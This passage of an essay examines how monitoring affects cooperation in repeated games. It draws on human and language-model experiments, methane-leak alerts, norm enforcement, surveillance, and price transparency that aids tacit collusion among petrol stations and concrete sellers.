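*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared perfect, public and private monitoring in the same stage game. Subjects sustained cooperation under all three. When signals were noisy, they used more complicated strategies and were more lenient about apparent defections, which reduced the damage from noise. People who already forgive bad signals have less to gain from more accurate ones than people who play the trigger strategy.

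People may also stop forgiving when the signals become more conclusive. In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024), students played a prisoner's dilemma with an 80 per cent chance of another round. Both players saw a signal about each player's move, and each signal was wrong 20 per cent of the time. In one treatment the errors were independent. In the other, two players who had made the same move always got matching signals, so if the signals differed, a player who had cooperated knew that the other had defected.

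According to the theory, only the treatment with linked signals should have supported cooperation. In that treatment, cooperating until the signals differed and then defecting forever would be an equilibrium. With independent errors, cooperation based on the public signals needed a discount factor of 0.81, just above the 0.8 in the experiment. Yet students cooperated at almost the same rate in both treatments, 78 per cent with linked signals and 79 per cent with independent errors.

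Many students understood the linked signals. Bao and colleagues estimate that 40 per cent used the strategy of defecting forever after a mismatch. But this made them much less forgiving. When a player had cooperated and only the signal about the partner was bad, the player cooperated again 33 per cent of the time with linked signals and 79 per cent with independent ones. In the last three games, cooperation fell over the first five rounds by 19 percentage points with linked signals and 9 points with independent ones.

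Players in both treatments could chat before every game, which probably raised cooperation in both and may have hidden some of the benefit of better signals. Still, the experiment suggests that certain detection may not help cooperation as much as optimists expect. It should deter defection, but some people defect anyway, and others then lack the doubt that would have led them to forgive.

### Talking before the first round

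If players mainly lack confidence in each other, a conversation might help even when they already have perfect information. Anwar and Georgalos tested this in their experiment with GPT-5.2. A three-minute chat before each game raised the share of rounds in which participants cooperated from 49 to 84 per cent. Chatting before every round raised it only slightly more, to 85 per cent.

Even without chat, the AI opened with cooperation in at least 98 per cent of games, while participants did so in 50 to 65 per cent. Given the experiment's payoffs, the trigger strategy was the better choice if the AI had at least a 27 per cent chance of cooperating. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40 per cent of participants always defected without chat, but almost none did with it. Participants without chat still learned something from playing, as joint cooperation rose from 34 per cent of rounds in the first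 three games to 52 per cent in the last three.

The treatment without chat took place at a different university from the other two treatments with the AI, so some of the difference may be due to the participants. But the effect is large, and chat has a similar effect between humans. Anwar and Georgalos took their design from an experiment by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler, who found that chat before a game raised cooperation between people by 53 percentage points in the condition they call perfect monitoring, where each signal about a move was still wrong 10 per cent of the time.

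In the conversations, participants also promised to cooperate and threatened to punish defection. They nearly always kept their promises, but when a partner defected, they carried out their threats only about half the time. Cooperation still held up well, so the threats may have mattered less than the shared expectation that both partners would cooperate.

### What language models settle on

Language models' choices can depend heavily on how a prompt describes their goal. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model 50 times what it would do at the start of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and after each possible outcome of the previous round. With a neutral prompt, all five models kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, and four always opened by cooperating. When the researchers added the sentence "Maximize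 your own number of points," Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting almost always, while Llama 3.3 used the trigger strategy and GPT-5 used a partly random strategy that could still cooperate.

The added sentence only stated the goal that game theory assumes players already have, without changing the payoffs or what the models could observe. In a long game, that goal is compatible with both cooperation and permanent defection, but three models apparently took the sentence as a reason to defect.

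Models can also fail to reach an equilibrium when it is the only one. Pal and colleagues told the models in advance that they would play each other for exactly ten rounds, which made defection in every round the only equilibrium outcome. Four of the five models cooperated in every round, and the fifth, GPT-5, defected only in the last.

In the CoopEval experiments, Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points and had them play each other in four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round with no further arrangement, all the models except the oldest, GPT-4o, nearly always defected. The researchers then tried several arrangements that make cooperation possible in equilibrium:

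- Under repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 80 per cent and saw the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw a record of their new partner's recent games. A fuller version added the records of that partner's earlier partners, and of those players' partners in turn.
- Under mediation, players could let a third party choose for them, following a published plan that depended on who else had delegated.
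- Under contracts, players could agree to pay each other depending on what each of them did.

A score of 0 means the payoff from universal defection, and 1 means the payoff from full cooperation.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, simpler records | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | not calculated |
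| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues point out that it remains an equilibrium under all of these arrangements for every player to defect and reject any contract. The scores are therefore some evidence of which equilibrium the models find, although they also reflect mistakes in how the models play.

All six models scored lower with fuller records than with simpler ones, though the difference is small compared with the variation between games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models also cooperated more under reputation when they saw fewer past rounds. *The Memory Curse* (2026) similarly reports that longer recall makes language-model agents less willing to cooperate. Pervasive monitoring may therefore not help agents who have trouble interpreting a complete record of everybody's conduct.

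A shared way of reading the records might help. In an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tewolde suggests that reputation may have done badly because the models had no way to agree on how to interpret a given history. Under mediation and contracts, each model proposed a plan and then all of them voted on which to use. In most cases, at least one proposal won approval from every player. The vote gave the models a chance to coordinate before they played, much as the chat did for people, which may partly explain why mediation and contracts scored higher. Tewolde also stresses that the ranking applies to these particular versions of each arrangement.

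The last column of the table shows what happened when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, selection led to almost full cooperation, which is good evidence for the optimists. However, the simulation started with equal shares of six models, several of which already cooperated with willing partners, and no new strategies could enter. Under repetition, if nearly everyone had defected at the start, a rare cooperator would have lost points to defectors and met hardly anyone to cooperate with.

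### Gossip with and without a shared meaning

When agents never meet the same partner twice, cooperation can depend on information about past conduct. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which one agent decides whether to give up some of its own payoff to provide a larger benefit to another. If only those two agents see the decision, nobody helps in equilibrium. If the recipient can post a message about the decision that everyone can read, patient agents can sustain cooperation, although universal defection remains an equilibrium.

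Without gossip, six of the eight language models never helped, and the other two helped 36 and 8 per cent of the time. With gossip, five models helped at least 94 per cent of the time and the other three 60 to 73 per cent. Monitoring clearly succeeded here, since agents mostly used information about strangers to cooperate. Results for some models varied greatly across the five runs, with standard errors of 22 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 24 for Qwen3. Some runs probably settled on cooperation while others didn't, even with the same model and rules.

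The gossip also conveyed judgements. Recipients wrote in words and chose one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only the signals 1 and 0 and didn't say which was good, cooperation dropped sharply. A signal with two values can report whether somebody helped only if everyone reads it the same way. Telling the agents what the numbers meant raised cooperation, though several models still cooperated less than with written gossip.

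The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may be better at interpreting records or finding cooperative equilibria, but they could still end up defecting, because a capable agent that correctly expects others to defect will defect too.

### Does evolution favour cooperation?

In evolutionary models, players rely on trial and imitation instead of careful reasoning. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and rare mutations introduce new ones. This seems to favour cooperation among patient traders, because defection's basin of attraction shrinks towards nothing as δ approaches 1. Roger Myerson made a similar point about tit for tat and permanent defection.

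Theoretical results differ, though. In the survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette cite several models in which, under certain conditions, only cooperative strategies are evolutionarily stable. Their earlier paper cites Oscar Volij's result that when players use simple automata and mutations are rare, the population spends nearly all its time in permanent defection. In a model by Philip Johnson, David Levine and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, cooperation prevails in the long run only if its payoff exceeds what an equilibrium would require. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that their experimental data contradict theories in which people always end up cooperating or always end up defecting, and support those in which cooperation needs sufficiently favourable conditions.

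A population might not stay in any one equilibrium. In *In and Out of Equilibrium I* (2016), Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen prove that when players are likely enough to meet again, mutations can move a population out of any equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A harmless mutant strategy can spread by chance until a second mutant can do better than everybody else.

For example, suppose everyone in the traders' game plays the trigger strategy. Nobody defects, so a trader who always sends, whatever happens, does just as well, and such traders can become common by chance. At a discount factor of 0.9, every cooperator earns 20 in total. A defector earns 3 from a trader who plays the trigger strategy and 30 from one who always sends. Once fewer than about 37 per cent of the population play the trigger strategy, a defector earns more than 20 on average, and defection spreads.

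A population of defectors can also shift to cooperation. Traders who send nothing at first but would return a favour do as well as permanent defectors while nobody sends anything. If these traders become common enough, one who sends the first parcel can do better than the rest, and cooperation returns. A population can therefore move in and out of cooperation over time.

Perfect monitoring of parcels doesn't stop this drift, because the trigger strategy and unconditional sending leave identical records until somebody defects. Occasional defectors can slow the drift. A trader who meets one loses 1 if they play the trigger strategy and 10 if they always send, so selection then favours traders who are prepared to stop sending. How much time a population spends cooperating depends on factors such as which mutations occur and how often, so this argument doesn't guarantee that the optimists are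 right.

### Small doubts and a chance to renegotiate

In *Robustness to Incomplete Information in Repeated Games* (2011), Sylvain Chassang and Satoru Takahashi asked which equilibria survive small doubts about payoffs. In each round of their model, there is a small chance that the players' payoffs differ from the usual ones. Each player must therefore consider that the other might have an unusual reason to defect, or might suspect them of having one. In a game like the traders', an equilibrium survives only if the planned move is in effect risk dominant in every round, once players count the future consequences of their current moves.

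If the traders use the trigger strategy, this requires

2/(1 − δ) − 1 > 3, or δ > 1/2.

A little doubt therefore raises the patience needed for this kind of cooperation from 1/3 to 1/2. Permanent defection survives such doubt at every discount factor, because a trader who expects no future reward does better by keeping the parcel, whatever the other trader does. Chassang and Takahashi also find that players can make cooperation more robust by punishing only the defector. Sending a parcel to someone who might not send one back is less risky if the sender can expect compensation later. Monitoring that identifies the defector helps players target the punishment.

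Renegotiation gives the optimists more support. Farrell and Maskin propose two tests. An equilibrium fails the stronger test if all the players could do better by moving to another equilibrium that would itself hold up to renegotiation. Permanent defection fails this test when the traders are patient enough, since both would gain by moving to the plan in which a defector makes amends and cooperation resumes. But it passes the weaker test, which only compares what a plan prescribes after different histories. Permanent defection prescribes the same thing after every history, so the plan contains nothing better to move to.

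Renegotiation helps an exploited trader much less. When A always sends and B sends every other round, any change that helps A hurts B, so they have no improvement to agree on.

The argument also assumes that players who would both gain from a better equilibrium will move to it. Dal Bó and Fréchette note that mutual cooperation passes most versions of the renegotiation test in five of their six treatments. But in two of those five, the student participants, who could not talk to each other, opened with cooperation only 19 and 26 per cent of the time.

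## Punishment and the behaviour it enforces

Most of the models so far assume that people who see a defection will respond to it and that the behaviour being enforced is worth having, which are premises 2 and 5 of the optimists' argument. Either premise can be false even when monitoring works perfectly, and the most reliable ways of getting people to punish work just as well for harmful rules as for useful ones.

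### Leaks that everybody can see

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) uses satellites, AI and scientific experts to find large methane leaks, and alerts governments and operators. Fixing such a leak often costs little or nothing. By June 2026 UNEP had issued more than 5,000 alerts across 33 countries, but it reported that 13 per cent of alerts get a response (UNEP, 2026). A response means only that somebody investigated the leak and sent information back, whether or not they repaired it.

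The share of alerts that lead to action has hardly changed in the past year. Reuters' *Super-warming methane gas is being tackled too slowly, UN says* (2025) put it at 12 per cent in October 2025, after a year in which it had been only 1 per cent. But one alert led to the repair of a decades-long leak in Algeria, and Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026) reports that operators had dealt with 46 major sources in 13 countries by November.

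The same satellites monitor every country, but responses to their methane alerts differ enormously. Ten countries respond to at least 80 per cent of their alerts, and Energy Connects' *Polluters Are Starting to Heed to UN Methane Warnings* names Yemen, Argentina and Oman as at or near 100 per cent. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, says that with this technology "inaction is not an oversight — it is a choice", though UNEP acknowledges in New Energy World's *More tools launched to get a grip on methane emissions* (2026) that low response rates in some countries point to technical barriers.

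UNEP can only encourage people to act. Penalties would have to come from national governments, which would bear the political burden of imposing them while the whole world shared the benefit. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency announced in October 2026 that it would propose rescinding its programme on very large leaks, according to Spark Climate Solutions' *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever*.

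### Who pays for the punishment

Suppose ten traders share a warehouse, and each is supposed to spend 1 per round on cleaning it. Any trader can lodge a complaint against another, which costs the complainer 0.1 and the target 0.5. Three complaints are enough to deter a shirker, since they take 1.5 from somebody who saved 1. The other nine traders all want those complaints lodged, but each would rather leave it to somebody else. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain, people who punish defectors provide a public good, so cooperators who don't punish can exploit them. Theorists call this second-order free-riding. Better cameras don't remove it, because a trader who sees the shirker can still leave the complaining to the eight others.

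Getting someone to punish a defector is barely a problem between two traders. Only the victim can respond, and the victim gains by responding when the plan has the defector make amends. In a larger group, the obvious remedy is to punish those who fail to punish. As discussed earlier, that can require harsher penalties at each further level, which players who discount the future will not find credible.

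Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, found a simpler arrangement. The players start on one path of play, and there is one punishment path for each player. Whenever someone departs from the current path, the group switches to that person's punishment path, whether the offence was shirking, refusing to punish a shirker or resisting their own punishment. The ten traders therefore need only eleven paths. Penalties don't have to escalate, because a player who fails to punish is then punished in turn. The plan in which a defecting trader makes amends already has this form.

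Abreu called such a set of punishments a simple penal code. Fudenberg and Maskin credit him with showing that strategies of this restricted kind can sustain any outcome possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. These outcomes include wasteful and exploitative ones as well as good ones.

A penal code also requires the group to know who failed to punish, which is often harder to observe than the original offence. AI monitoring could make this much easier, because a system can log who saw a report and who acted on it. In principle, monitoring can therefore support premise 2 as well as premise 1. But the group must still have settled on the code, and ignoring every offence remains an equilibrium.

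Punishment can also persist in evolutionary models in other ways. In Henrich and Boyd's model, people copy successful neighbours but also tend slightly to copy the majority. When nearly everybody cooperates and punishes, people rarely need to punish anyone, and even more rarely need to punish a non-punisher. The advantage of not punishing therefore shrinks at each further level of punishment, until the slight tendency to copy the majority outweighs it. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model of collective punishment by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles. In that model, punishers first signal that they are willing to punish and go ahead only if enough others are willing too, so nobody has to punish alone.

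People also punish when theory predicts they won't. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens. Every token paid into a common pot returned 0.4 to each member, so contributing it cost the contributor 0.6 and earned the group 1.6. Members saw one another's contributions, and in some rounds they could pay to reduce another member's earnings. When groups stayed together, about half the subjects contributed nothing in the last round if punishment was unavailable, while more than 80 per cent contributed everything if it was available. Even when the groups changed every round, so that a punisher could expect no later benefit, contributions were two to four times as high with punishment.

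This is probably the best evidence for premise 2, but it comes from small groups in which each person could see how little the free rider had paid. An operator who ignores a leak in another country arouses less anger.

### When checking is the chore

Finding out what happened may also have a cost. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model developers who choose whether to make their AI systems safe and users who choose whether to adopt them. Some users always adopt and never check. Others check what the developer did, at a cost, and stop using an unsafe product after the first round. A more trusting group checks every round at first, but only occasionally after a run of good conduct by the developer.

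In the main example, adoption is worth 4 per round to each side if the system is safe. Safety costs the developer 0.5, the penalty for skipping it is only 0.1, and each user deals with the same developer for ten rounds. An unsafe developer averages 3.9 per round from a user who never checks and 0.39 from one who does, while a safe developer gets 3.5 from either. If everybody is willing to adopt, safety is more profitable as long as at least 11 or 12 per cent of users check. But once all developers are safe, checking lowers a user's payoff without finding anything. Users then give up checking, which is a form of second-order free-riding, and unsafe products become profitable again.

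The simulation results fit this reasoning. When the checking cost was low, developers ended up fully safe despite the weak penalty. At a checking cost of 0.5, the population cycled between safe and unsafe products. At a cost of 1, it collapsed, with developers making unsafe systems and users refusing them.

Bashir and colleagues also worked out which simple long-run states are stable:

| State | Stable when |
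|---|---|
| Safe systems that everybody adopts | The penalty exceeds the cost of safety |
| Unsafe systems that everybody adopts | The penalty is below the cost of safety, and unsafe systems still benefit users |
| Unsafe systems that nobody adopts | Unsafe systems harm users |

The paper concludes that good outcomes require both cheap checking and strong penalties, which is sensible advice, but its results don't quite establish it. The runs with cheap checking reached full safety with a penalty far below the cost of safety, so strong penalties weren't always necessary. The two together aren't always sufficient either. If unsafe systems harm users, the state in which nobody adopts is stable at any penalty and any cost of checking, because a developer with no customers has no reason to pay for safety. The model also applies its penalty automatically, without specifying who would impose it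 or why.

### Enforcing anything at all

Boyd and Richerson (1992) gave the general warning in their title, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. They studied groups whose members interact repeatedly and in which more successful strategies spread. One strategy, which they called moralistic, is to perform some required act and punish everybody in bad standing. A member gets into bad standing by failing to perform the act or failing to punish somebody else in bad standing.

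The logic is easiest to follow in the warehouse, if all ten traders are moralists.

1. A trader who skips the required act saves 1 and then faces nine complaints, which take 4.5.
2. A trader who performs the act but doesn't complain about an offender saves 0.1. That puts the trader in bad standing too, and complaints from the eight others take 4.
3. The same rule applies to anyone who spares that trader, so further levels of punishment need no further rules.
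4. When everyone complies, there is nobody to complain about, and a moralist pays for little except the act itself.

Nothing in these steps depends on what the act is. With n members, a penalty of p from each and a private cost of c for performing the act, the first step requires only

(n − 1)p > c,

where c is net of any benefit that people get from their own act. The benefit to everybody else doesn't appear.

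Now suppose that instead of cleaning, each trader must burn stock worth 1 every round, and that the smoke from each fire does 0.2 of damage to every other trader. Each trader then loses 2.8 per round, 1 from the burned stock and 1.8 from the smoke of the other nine fires. A trader who stops burning stock saves 1 and loses 4.5, as before. All ten would be better off without the rule, but none gains by breaking it.

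Boyd and Richerson also found a kind of punishment that is safer in this respect. If one member gains at least as much from making the others cooperate as they lose by punishing them, some punishers can persist even when nobody punishes those who don't join in. These punishers would have no motive to enforce the burning of stock. But this becomes harder as groups grow, because a single punisher has more people to discipline. The moralistic rule works in large groups because it doesn't depend on whether the enforcer gains more from enforcement than they lose.

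Competition between groups may still displace harmful rules. Traders from a smoky warehouse might move to a clean one or copy it, and this kind of competition is central to Henrich and Boyd's explanation of why real norms are often useful. The process takes time and requires groups that differ and people who are free to compare them.

### Punished for cooperating

Real groups do punish the wrong people. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a token version of the game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds. Members saw what the others had contributed and could spend one token to take three from somebody else.

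When punishment was possible, participants contributed an average of 18 of their 20 tokens in Boston and 5.7 in Athens. Participants everywhere punished free riders, but in some cities they also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, often enough to cancel the usual benefit of punishment. Revenge probably explains part of this. Participants did not learn who had punished them, but free riders who wanted to retaliate could reasonably suspect the high contributors. Participants punished cooperators more often where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak.

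The groups in Boston and Athens had equally good monitoring and equally good tools for punishing. More accurate information could not have closed the gap between them, because their information was already perfect.

People may also enforce rules they privately reject. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) staged a wine tasting in which participants came under pressure to agree with an apparent majority's wrong judgement. Participants who went along with the majority then criticised a lone dissenter's ability in public, but not in private. The same happened in a second experiment, with judgements of an academic text. In a third, observers thought people who enforced a norm believed in it more sincerely, which gives insincere conformists a reason to enforce it.

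This suggests a drawback to recording who punishes. Such records discourage people from ignoring violations, but they also make punishing a way to prove loyalty. When people enforce a norm they don't believe in, it looks more popular than it is, so even a perfect record of conduct can mislead everyone about what the group wants. The experiments were brief and the stakes were small, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how long it could keep a real community following an unpopular norm.

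### When only one side can watch

Suppose trader A can see everything B does and uses this to dictate terms. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent*, discovered strategies that force a fixed relation between two players' long-run payoffs. Some are extortionate. With the traders' payoffs, for example, A can send a parcel with a probability of 60 per cent after receiving one and never send otherwise. If B sends in a share q of the rounds, A sends in a share 0.6q. Since a parcel costs 1 to send and is worth 3 to receive, A averages

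3q − 0.6q = 2.4q,

and B averages

3 × 0.6q − q = 0.8q.

A therefore earns three times as much as B whatever B does. B can earn more only by sending more often, which increases A's earnings even more. B does best by sending every parcel, which earns B an average of 0.8 and A an average of 2.4.

Press and Dyson pointed out some of the strategy's limits themselves. If B understands what A is doing, B faces an ultimatum and can refuse to send until A offers better terms. Two extortioners who meet end up with nothing. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that extortioners therefore can't stay common in a large population whose members all play one another, though they can help cooperators replace defectors. Extortioners do better in small populations, or when two separate populations play each other. The last case resembles a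 world of watchers and watched, where the watchers rarely deal with one another.

Experiments with people gave mixed results. In *Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), people played against computer programs. Extortionate programs earned more than their human partners, but people withheld some cooperation at their own expense, and generous programs earned more than extortionate ones in the end. *Extortion Can Outperform Generosity in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) used much longer games, and extortion earned more than generosity when people also knew that their partner was a computer. People may therefore resist extortion less when they face software whose behaviour won't change if they refuse to cooperate.

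But one-sided monitoring isn't enough for extortion. If B can never see what A sends, B's conduct can't depend on it, so A has no reason to send anything. B can foresee this, so B sends nothing either. Permanent defection is then the only equilibrium outcome, and A gains nothing from seeing more than B. To gain from it, A must be able to commit to a strategy, for instance by publishing a program that B can verify. A state could instead impose penalties on the people it watches.

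Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined Chinese local governments' procurement contracts with news data on unrest. They found that public security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI after local unrest. To test whether the technology reduced unrest, they looked at weather that makes protests more likely. Such weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology.

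That is unusually good evidence that monitoring combined with state power changes behaviour. It doesn't show whether grievances fell or people merely stopped expressing them together, and data drawn from news reports can miss protests the press didn't cover. The success is awkward for the optimists because joining a protest is a form of cooperation, with a private risk and a shared benefit. The monitoring appears to have enforced obedience to the state by breaking up cooperation among citizens.

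### Norms that nobody can try breaking

In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney warn of systems that notice every breach of a rule and respond at once. Their example is Lao Duan, a Chinese man whom the authorities blacklisted after he lost his job and couldn't repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised him at an intersection, and a billboard showed his face and name with a message that he was untrustworthy. This kind of display encourages passers-by to join in the punishment.

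Schneier and Penney's main argument is about how norms change. Same-sex relationships and marijuana were once widely considered immoral as well as illegal. Over decades, many people came to see them as moral, and the law changed later. That shift required people who were willing to break the law and show others that no harm followed. If AI surveillance deters all such experiments, Schneier and Penney write, "social progress becomes impossible".

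The example of the warehouse where traders burn stock shows how this could work. When the others notice every breach, a trader who stops burning saves 1 but loses 4.5 to complaints. If they noticed only one breach in five, the expected loss would be 0.9, so a single trader could profitably stop and the others could see that nothing bad happened. With complete monitoring, traders who stop burning and stop complaining about one another gain only if at least seven of the ten do so together, even counting the smoke they spare one another. Better detection therefore prevents the small experiments that might let the group discover that its rule is harmful.

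The same arithmetic also protects the rule about cleaning. Weak monitoring lets people test bad norms, but it also lets them erode good ones, and nobody can always tell in advance which norms are good. Calling change "impossible" is also too strong, because people can argue openly for it where speech is safe, or learn from places with different rules. Schneier and Penney say there is no real historical precedent for surveillance of this kind, so the size of the effect is unknown. But they identify a drawback that the optimists leave out of their forecasts, and it grows as enforcement approaches perfection.

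### Watching the watchers

Brin replies that citizens should be able to watch the people watching them, as in his city where anyone can view the camera feeds. Schneier has long objected that equal disclosure doesn't create equal power. A police officer can arrest a citizen based on what the officer learns, while the citizen can usually only complain about the officer.

Repeated-game theory supports Brin up to a point. If B can see what A sends, B can withhold parcels until A behaves better, which is impossible when only A can see. But both the unequal split and the equal one then become equilibria. Citizens who watch a government also have to act together. Weingast's (1997) *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* models a ruler who can abuse either of two groups and loses power only if both resist. Each group loses something by resisting, and everyone sees what happens.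 If each group expects the other to resist any abuse, the ruler respects both. In another equilibrium, the ruler openly abuses one group and shares the proceeds with the other.

Trials of police body cameras have had conflicting results. In Rialto, a small Californian city, Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2015) found that officers used force about twice as often on shifts without cameras as on shifts with them. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) ran a much larger trial in Washington, D.C., with more than 2,000 officers, and found no detectable effect on use of force or complaints. Neither trial fully tests Brin's proposal, since the police held the footage.

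Olken (2007) came closer in *Monitoring Corruption*, a field experiment on road building in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Engineers estimated what each road should have cost and compared this with what officials said they had spent. In some villages, Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4 to 100 per cent, which cut the share of money that went missing by eight percentage points. In others, he encouraged ordinary villagers to attend the meetings where officials accounted for the spending. This made little difference on average, and reduced losses only where villagers had less opportunity to leave the monitoring to others and local elites had less chance to take over the process.

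## Collusion under transparency

In the warehouse where traders had to burn stock, the harmful rule hurt the people who followed it. A cartel's rule benefits its members at their customers' expense. Two firms that keep prices high can face the same repeated game as two traders who exchange parcels. Most of what helps the traders cooperate, including prompt and accurate monitoring, therefore also helps the firms collude, although some cartels do better with privacy.

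### A cartel of two petrol stations

Two neighbouring petrol stations can each charge a low price, which earns 1 per unit sold, or a high price, which earns 2. Drivers buy less when both prices are high, and many switch to the cheaper station when only one price is high.

| Prices | Monthly sales | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | 7 each | 7 each |
| Both high | 4.5 each | 9 each |
| One low, one high | 10 at the low price, 3 at the high price | 10 and 6 |

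The high price is the monopoly price, because a single owner would charge it at both stations. Each station earns 7 when both charge the low price. If we count that profit as 0, each station gets 2 when both charge the high price. When only one charges the low price, it gets 3 and the other gets -1. These are the traders' payoffs, with the high price as cooperation and the low price as defection.

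The trigger strategy therefore sustains the monopoly price at any discount factor of at least 1/3. The stations don't need to sign an agreement or even talk. Economists call this tacit collusion, as opposed to explicit collusion, in which firms communicate about prices.

The drivers are not players in this game. When both stations charge the high price, drivers buy 9 units instead of 14 and pay 1 more for each. That costs them 9, plus whatever benefit they would have had from the other 5 units, while the two stations together gain only 4.

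How fast the stations detect price cuts matters a great deal. Let each round be a month, and suppose a station can give secret discounts for k months before the other finds out and retaliates. The discounter gets 3 in each of those months and 0 afterwards, so discounting doesn't pay if

3(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) ≤ 2/(1 − δ), which means δᵏ ≥ 1/3.

If detection takes a year, the stations can hold the monopoly price only if the monthly discount factor is at least 0.91. If it takes three months, 0.69 is enough. If software detects a price cut and responds within a day, each round effectively lasts a day, and the stations could hold the monopoly price even with a 60 per cent chance each day that the market would disappear by the next.

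Better-informed drivers, by contrast, make collusion harder. Suppose more drivers compare prices, so that an undercutting station sells 12 units instead of 10 and earns 5 instead of 3. Collusion then requires δᵏ ≥ 3/5. At a monthly discount factor of 0.9, the stations can tolerate a detection delay of at most four months, down from ten. This calculation holds the profit at low prices fixed. If comparison shopping also reduced that profit, a price war would hurt the stations more, which would make collusion easier.

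### Secret discounts and price wars

George Stigler made detection the central problem of cartels in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). A firm that has agreed to a high price can still offer a customer a secret discount, and its rivals notice only that some of their customers have left. Customers leave for other reasons too, so the rivals can't be sure that a discount was the cause. Stigler concluded that firms collude most effectively against buyers who fully report the prices they are offered, such as governments that open sealed bids in public.

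In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter showed that a cartel with poor information can survive, though it has occasional price wars even though no member ever cheats. In their model, firms compete for a fixed time whenever the market price falls too low, then return to colluding. The firms all know that weak demand caused the low price, but they still fight the price war, for the same reason the traders respond to false alarms.

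The petrol stations can do the same if they can't see each other's discounts but both read a monthly survey of what drivers pay. The survey comes out low with probability p if both charge the high price and q if one gives secret discounts. After a low result, both charge the low price for T months. The value of the plan in a normal month is

V = 2 + δ[(1 − p)V + pδᵀV],

and a station has no reason to discount if δ(q − p)(1 − δᵀ)V ≥ 1. The table shows the shortest price war that satisfies this condition at a discount factor of 0.9.

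| Survey | Length of price war | Share of months at the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2, q = 0.5 | 4 months | 56% |
| p = 0.1, q = 0.9 | 1 month | 91% |
| No errors | any length, never needed | 100% |

A more accurate survey produces fewer false alarms. This makes the stations better off and the drivers worse off, since drivers got low prices only because of false alarms.

### When governments published prices

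Danish sellers of ready-mixed concrete used to publish list prices and give individual customers confidential discounts, typically of 25 to 31 per cent. In October 1993 the competition authority decided to collect actual invoice prices from 18 plants and publish them by firm, hoping builders would shop around. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices of the two published grades rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2 per cent.

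The timing and pattern suggest collusion. The first figures appeared in April 1994 and the next in early July. Between April and July, prices at four plants around Aarhus rose by 20 to 25 per cent. Prices there had varied by up to 30 per cent around the average, but by the end of the period they varied by only 2 to 4 per cent, mainly because the largest discounts had disappeared. Cement, the main ingredient, had become cheaper. Construction was recovering from a recession, but in 1987 the industry had produced much more concrete with less than half its capacity.

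Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before 1994 and no comparison region without publication, so they couldn't rule out every other cause. The authority stopped publishing the figures in 1996. Until then, it had provided monitoring that the firms would have struggled to organise themselves. A firm that gives secret discounts has good reason to lie about them to its trade association, whereas invoices collected by a government are credible.

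A study of Chile has a stronger design. In 2012 the government required petrol stations to post their prices on a public website and update them within 15 minutes of a change at the pump. Regions joined between March and July, so Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, could compare stations that had already joined with stations that had not. Posting prices online raised stations' margins by about 9 per cent on average. The sample contained only four groups of regions with different starting dates, which makes the uncertainty in this estimate hard to measure, though Luco used statistical methods designed for this problem.

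Luco also had location data from an app that drivers used to look up prices. Margins rose least in the areas where drivers searched most, and fell in some of them. Drivers in richer areas searched more, so the policy probably cost poorer drivers the most. In his model, as in the petrol-station example, faster detection raises the prices that firms can sustain, and a larger share of informed buyers lowers them.

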